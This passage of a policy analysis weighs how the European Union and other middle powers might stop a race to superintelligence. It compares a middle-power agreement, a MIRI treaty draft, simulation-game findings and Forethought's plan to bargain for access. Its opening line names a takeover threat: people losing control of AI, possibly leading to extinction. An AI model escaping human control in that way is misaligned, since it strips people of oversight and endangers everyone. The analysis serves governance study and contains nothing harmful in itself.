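- people lose control of the AI, possibly leading to human extinction.

Middle powers cannot win such a race, and none can reliably stop it alone. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could delay it by withholding chips or the machines that make them, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. A nuclear-armed state, which in the Union means France, could threaten to use its weapons. Amadori and colleagues consider this threat very shaky, because nobody could define exactly which research would trigger it and there is no small first step in carrying it out.

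That leaves what they call the Vassal's Wager, in which a middle power sides with one superpower and hopes for the best. For the wager to succeed, the superpower must win the race, keep control of its AI, avoid war with its rivals and then respect its ally's sovereignty. As an illustration, if each step had a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of all four succeeding would be 24%.

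The argument depends on a runaway lead, but the gap between released American and Chinese models shows no sign of one so far. Amadori and colleagues expect middle powers to lose diplomatic influence even if progress levels off, as foreign companies automate those countries' economies.

### An agreement that starts without the superpowers

In a follow-up paper, the same researchers propose a binding agreement among middle powers to prevent superintelligence. No superpower has to join at first. The plan has five steps:

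1. The agreement takes effect once its signatories represent at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Until then, no member has to confront a superpower.
2. Members limit their own AI development and allow others to check that they comply.
3. They control exports of AI hardware and software, and restrict imports of AI services from non-members.
4. They impose heavier penalties as an outsider's research becomes more dangerous, moving from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
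5. They treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack, which would let members claim a right of self-defence in extreme cases.

The agreement would set out in advance which conduct triggers which penalty. All members would act together, so a superpower could not easily single one out for retaliation. As the group grew, staying outside would cost more. Eventually one superpower might gain more by joining and isolating its rival than by continuing to race. The researchers stress that this works best early, because a government that expects to win within a few years may accept almost any economic loss.

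The European Union produces about 18% of world output at market exchange rates, so it would almost meet the economic condition alone, but it has only 5 to 6% of the world's population. A coalition of the Union and India would meet both conditions. Without India, even a coalition of the Union, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil would not meet the population condition.

### Why voluntary coalitions tend to be small or shallow

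An agreement is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Economists apply this test to climate treaties because no world government can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it. In 1994 Scott Barrett showed that self-enforcing treaties tend to attract many members only when cooperation achieves little more than states would achieve on their own.

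An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are 20 equal countries. Restraint costs a country 10 and brings a benefit of 4 to every country, including itself. If all 20 restrain themselves, each gains 80 − 10 = 70. But the agreement unravels:

1. Two members would each get a benefit of 8 for a cost of 10, so a group needs at least three.
2. In a group of three, each member gains 12 − 10 = 2. If one leaves, restraint no longer pays for the other two, so they stop and the leaver gets nothing. All three therefore stay.
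3. In a group of four, each member gains 6. If one leaves, the other three carry on and the leaver gets 12 for free, so it leaves.

Every group larger than three breaks up for the same reason, so three countries restrain themselves and the other 17 free-ride. All 20 could instead sign a shallow agreement that requires only measures each would take anyway, but that would change nothing.

#### What trade penalties change

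Suppose that each member also restricts trade, which lowers every outsider's payoff by 0.5. A country that joins 12 existing members loses 10 through restraint, but it gains 4 from that restraint and avoids 6 in trade penalties, so it breaks even. Every later country does better by joining. The table adds two complications in turn.

| Situation | Members needed before the rest do at least as well by joining |
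|---|---|
| No penalties | Never |
| Each outsider loses 0.5 per member | 12 |
| Each member also loses 0.2 per outsider it penalises | 14 |
| A superpower also retaliates, costing each member 3 | 19 |

If each member lost more than 3.5 to retaliation, even the last outsider would refuse to join. William Nordhaus found in a 2015 model of "climate clubs" that modest tariffs on non-members could hold together a large coalition that would not form without the tariffs.

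The coalition's starting size also affects the penalties it needs. A coalition that starts with four of 20 countries (20%) would need penalties of 1.5 per member instead of 0.5 to draw in the rest. This suggests that an agreement taking effect at the proposed threshold would have to impose severe penalties from the start or recruit more members quickly.

A bloc with a common trade policy has an advantage in leading a coalition. If eight of the 20 countries decided together, each would gain 32 from their joint restraint and lose 10, so they would restrain themselves without waiting for others. In the table's second row, only four more countries would then have to join before the rest followed. The Union could act as such a group because it has exclusive power over trade, and a member state cannot opt out of a trade measure the Union has adopted.

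The example also leaves out a difference between AI and climate change. Every country's emissions warm the planet, but restraint by a country without a frontier AI developer prevents very little dangerous research. Most of the benefit of a middle-power agreement would come only when the United States and China stopped, so its value depends on whether its penalties can get them to stop.

How much pressure it takes to get the superpowers to hold back depends on what they want. Penalties matter most if each would rather race whatever the other does. If they are in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, reliable inspections might achieve more than sanctions.

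### Which steps the Union could take

| Step | How the Union would decide | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Limit training by companies in the Union | Majority | Purely military AI stays with governments |
| Add chip-making equipment to the common export list | Majority | National authorities decide on licences |
| Restrict AI services from non-members | Majority as trade policy, unanimity as a sanction | Europeans would lose models they use |
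| Impose sanctions or an embargo | Unanimity | One government can refuse |
| Join the whole agreement | Unanimity, and almost certainly approval in each member state | One national parliament can block it |
| Use force | No Union procedure can order it | Each government commands its own forces |

The Union could therefore take the early steps by majority, although the Dutch government would still decide on licences for ASML's machines. Sanctions need a unanimous foreign policy decision before the Council can turn them into trade law by majority. The line between a trade measure and a sanction would cause disputes. A ban on American AI services meant to stop American research would look much more like a sanction than a product safety rule.

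Fixing the penalties in advance would mean that governments made the hardest decision when they signed the agreement, rather than during a crisis. Each government would still have a veto, because every new set of sanctions would need unanimous consent. A government could break a promise to consent, and the Court of Justice generally has no power over foreign policy.

Small groups of member states have avoided delay in other areas by acting on their own, as seven did with their shared research laboratory. They could not do that with a trade embargo, because the Union sets trade policy. A national government can restrict exports for security reasons but cannot impose a general embargo of its own.

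Majority decisions can also be slow. DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, criticised the European Parliament for referring the Union's trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur to the Court of Justice, a step DGAP expected to delay the deal for years. Opponents of an AI agreement could use the same procedure.

The self-defence step is the furthest from the Union's powers. The United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence against armed attack, and treating research in another country as such an attack would stretch that right a long way. Austria, Ireland and Malta, which are militarily neutral, would probably object. Even if all 27 governments signed, each would decide for itself whether to send forces, and a superpower would consider this when judging whether the threat was credible.

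### Leverage and retaliation

The Union has economic leverage over the United States and China. The Jacques Delors Institute's *Relearning the Language of Power* (2026) counts 67 critical goods for which the United States gets more than 80% of its imports from the Union, and 41 for which China does. These goods include insulin, ingredients for medicines, and machinery for farming and paper-making. Coordinating export controls with Japan would increase the pressure on China.

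These figures are shares of imports from 2021 to 2023, so they overstate dependence where a country also makes the product at home. Some export restrictions would also be hard to use. Withholding insulin, for example, would harm patients long before it slowed an AI laboratory, and European voters would be unlikely to support it.

Export controls also weaken as the target finds substitutes. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, gives the example of Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, which responded by building up its own producers. EUV machines are much harder to copy than chemicals, but the example supports Amadori's view that control of a supply chain gains a few years at most. Liu prefers small coalitions of middle powers in which each supplies a part the others need, which gives them bargaining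 power without a threat of embargo.

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, praises the middle-power agreement for its honesty about what restraint would take but considers it politically impossible. He objects that it has "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". Washington could tempt one member state with better access to chips or another with a larger American garrison. In 2025 it let both the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy advanced chips, but in July 2026 it lifted the limits only for the Emirates.

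Amadori's group acknowledges that the first version of the plan did not deal with these offers. The group suggests heavy penalties for members that defect, and thinks governments that truly fear extinction or permanent domination would be hard to win over with such offers. But the 27 governments do not all fear these outcomes equally, and those nearest Russia face a more immediate threat.

Leicht also objects that the plan would require governments to use scarce influence for a benefit to the whole world. The free-riding example supports this objection, since a country counts only its own share of that benefit. He accepts that chip-producing countries might use their leverage anyway if AI damaged their economies badly enough, although he thinks doing so would be economically suicidal.

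The Union could use its anti-coercion law against an American tariff meant to force it out of the agreement, but countermeasures would cost European exporters money. The Toda Peace Institute's *What can middle powers do when the rules based order is disputed* (2026) predicts that middle-power coalitions in general will produce inertia, and advises members to use their leverage with Washington directly.

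### How close the possible members are

A coalition needs partners whose rules already resemble its own. The best evidence on this is a survey of 20 middle-power jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues. Only the Union and South Korea use a test of capability, such as the computing power used in training, to decide which models their rules cover. Most of the others rely on a written description of the technology, and three have no definition of general-purpose AI.

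An agreement against superintelligence would have to ban AI with certain capabilities, however people used it. The survey found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 concern a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. Only about a fifth of the capability bans are legally binding, and none of the 127 prohibitions sets a level of capability at which it takes effect. More than half also do not specify who would detect a breach, so the coalition would have to build an inspectorate almost from scratch.

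The United Arab Emirates would be an unlikely member of a coalition that threatened Washington with sanctions, although nearly three-quarters of the prohibitions on loss of control over AI are in documents from the country. Chatham House describes it as a model of deliberate alignment with the United States in exchange for American chips and data centres.

South Korea looks more promising. It has binding duties for developers and makes many of the memory chips that AI systems need. Japan covers all four areas that Schwab and colleagues examined but has no binding law in any of them. Japanese and South Korean export controls, together with the Dutch licences, would cover much of the chip supply chain. But both countries depend on American protection at least as much as the Union does.

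The survey excludes defence and national security, so it gives no evidence on whether these governments would restrain their armies. It also draws its categories partly from the AI Act, which makes it easier for the Union to score well.

Schwab and colleagues also cite research arguing that binding global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. That would be a problem for the middle-power agreement, which works best before the danger is obvious.

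### A treaty led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start with the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that believes developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years if both countries paused but let others continue.

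Their draft treaty would therefore start with the two leaders and draw in nearly everyone else. Its main rules are much stricter than any law in force:

- no training run above 10^24 calculations;
- official approval and monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24;
- no more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025, outside monitored sites;
- limits on research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating easier.

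The ceiling is a tenth of the threshold for the AI Act's strictest duties. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the shared laboratory of seven member states would reach it in about three days, and an AI gigafactory in less than nine hours. The Union would have to place its new computing centres under inspection and give up large training runs, including any future attempt to catch up. Such a promise would pass the test of giving up something of value.

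Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips, and inspectors would check how operators used the known ones. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the middle-power agreement, made the same case for enforcement in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026. He compared the large industrial process behind advanced AI to the one needed for nuclear weapons, which other countries can largely trace. The comparison is weaker for software, because better algorithms let a developer achieve more with the same chips. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research, which is much harder to monitor than a data centre.

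If sanctions failed, the draft would accept narrow cyber and military operations against sites developing superintelligence, according to MIRI's *Summary*. The United States and China have the forces for such operations, but the Union does not.

An executive council of those two countries would run the agreement. Other states could join it if they had significant power or particular influence over AI development. The Netherlands might qualify because of ASML, while the Union as a whole would have a weaker claim despite its larger economy.

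MIRI's draft would bring in the military force and direct control over laboratories that middle powers lack, but it needs the consent of the two governments least willing to give it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that the United States would give up its lead. Amadori's group sees the plans as complementary. Middle powers would apply the pressure, and everyone who joined would then accept checks like those MIRI proposes.

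### What simulation games found

The two plans depend on states keeping their promises under pressure, which role-playing games can explore. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) analyses 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each turn the teams choose policies and divide up their research effort, and a game leader decides the results, sometimes with dice.

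Only a few games produced agreements to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and players often broke these agreements. Hurried negotiations near the end usually failed. No team postponed using its most advanced AI because of safety fears, although game leaders offered that choice in almost every game. Players who stopped before reaching that level of AI often got better results. The best outcomes came from trust built over years and from treaties with strong verification.

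Two other findings are relevant to a European coalition. Interruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and they made conflict more likely. In trials before the 43 games, the organisers added teams that neither did advanced AI research nor governed anyone who did. These teams had few useful moves and tended not to change the outcome much.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The three people who led the games also designed them and drew the conclusions. Only 17 of the 43 sessions had written reports. Many of the players already worked on AI or were training to do so, and the game's main purpose was teaching. The rules may also have encouraged cheating, because a game leader sometimes asked each party in secret whether it would keep the agreement.

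None of the standard teams represented Europe. The early trials with extra teams did not test a coalition with a large market, control over lithography machines and a schedule of sanctions. A fairer test would add a European side, first as one player and then as several players who each hold a veto, with the Dutch player deciding on ASML's licences. If the single player changed the superpowers' behaviour and the separate players did not, that would show how much influence Europe loses through divided authority.

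### Bargaining for access instead

Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers against building frontier models or beginning by trying to stop their development. Its researcher Tom Davidson wants them to help the United States compete with China in return for lasting access to American AI, including for their armed forces. They would host data centres and invest in American AI companies, but keep open the option of selling chips and chip-making equipment to China instead, since Washington has little reason to reward allies who have no alternative.

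This is a conditional form of the Vassal's Wager, because the ally keeps a way out. Chatham House recommends a similar approach for countries that align with a superpower, including written guarantees and a plan for leaving. It also sees the Union as the most developed example of countries pooling their power over AI, and pooling makes it harder for a superpower to isolate one of them.

The threat to turn to China is the weakest part of the plan for Europe. It would require the Dutch government to reverse export controls it adopted partly for its own security, and it would alarm the member states that rely most on American troops. Davidson concedes that the idea is far outside what governments would consider today.

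Davidson has a fallback in case the United States pulls too far ahead. Middle powers would first demand a pause. If Washington refused, they would ask it to design superintelligence never to help attack other countries or take away their sovereignty. The current president's promise would not be enough, because a later president could retrain the system. He admits that a truly binding version would permanently hand military and political power to AI, which many Americans would think insane, and that other countries would struggle to verify it.

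Forethought's plan would use assets such as chip-making machines to help the United States win the race, while the middle-power agreement would withhold them to stop it, so a government cannot follow both. The Union's divided authority makes it easier to start bargaining for access, because one government can negotiate data centres or model access for itself, as France tried to do with Anthropic in June. A sanctions coalition needs all 27 member governments, and each separate access deal gives another government a reason to refuse to join.
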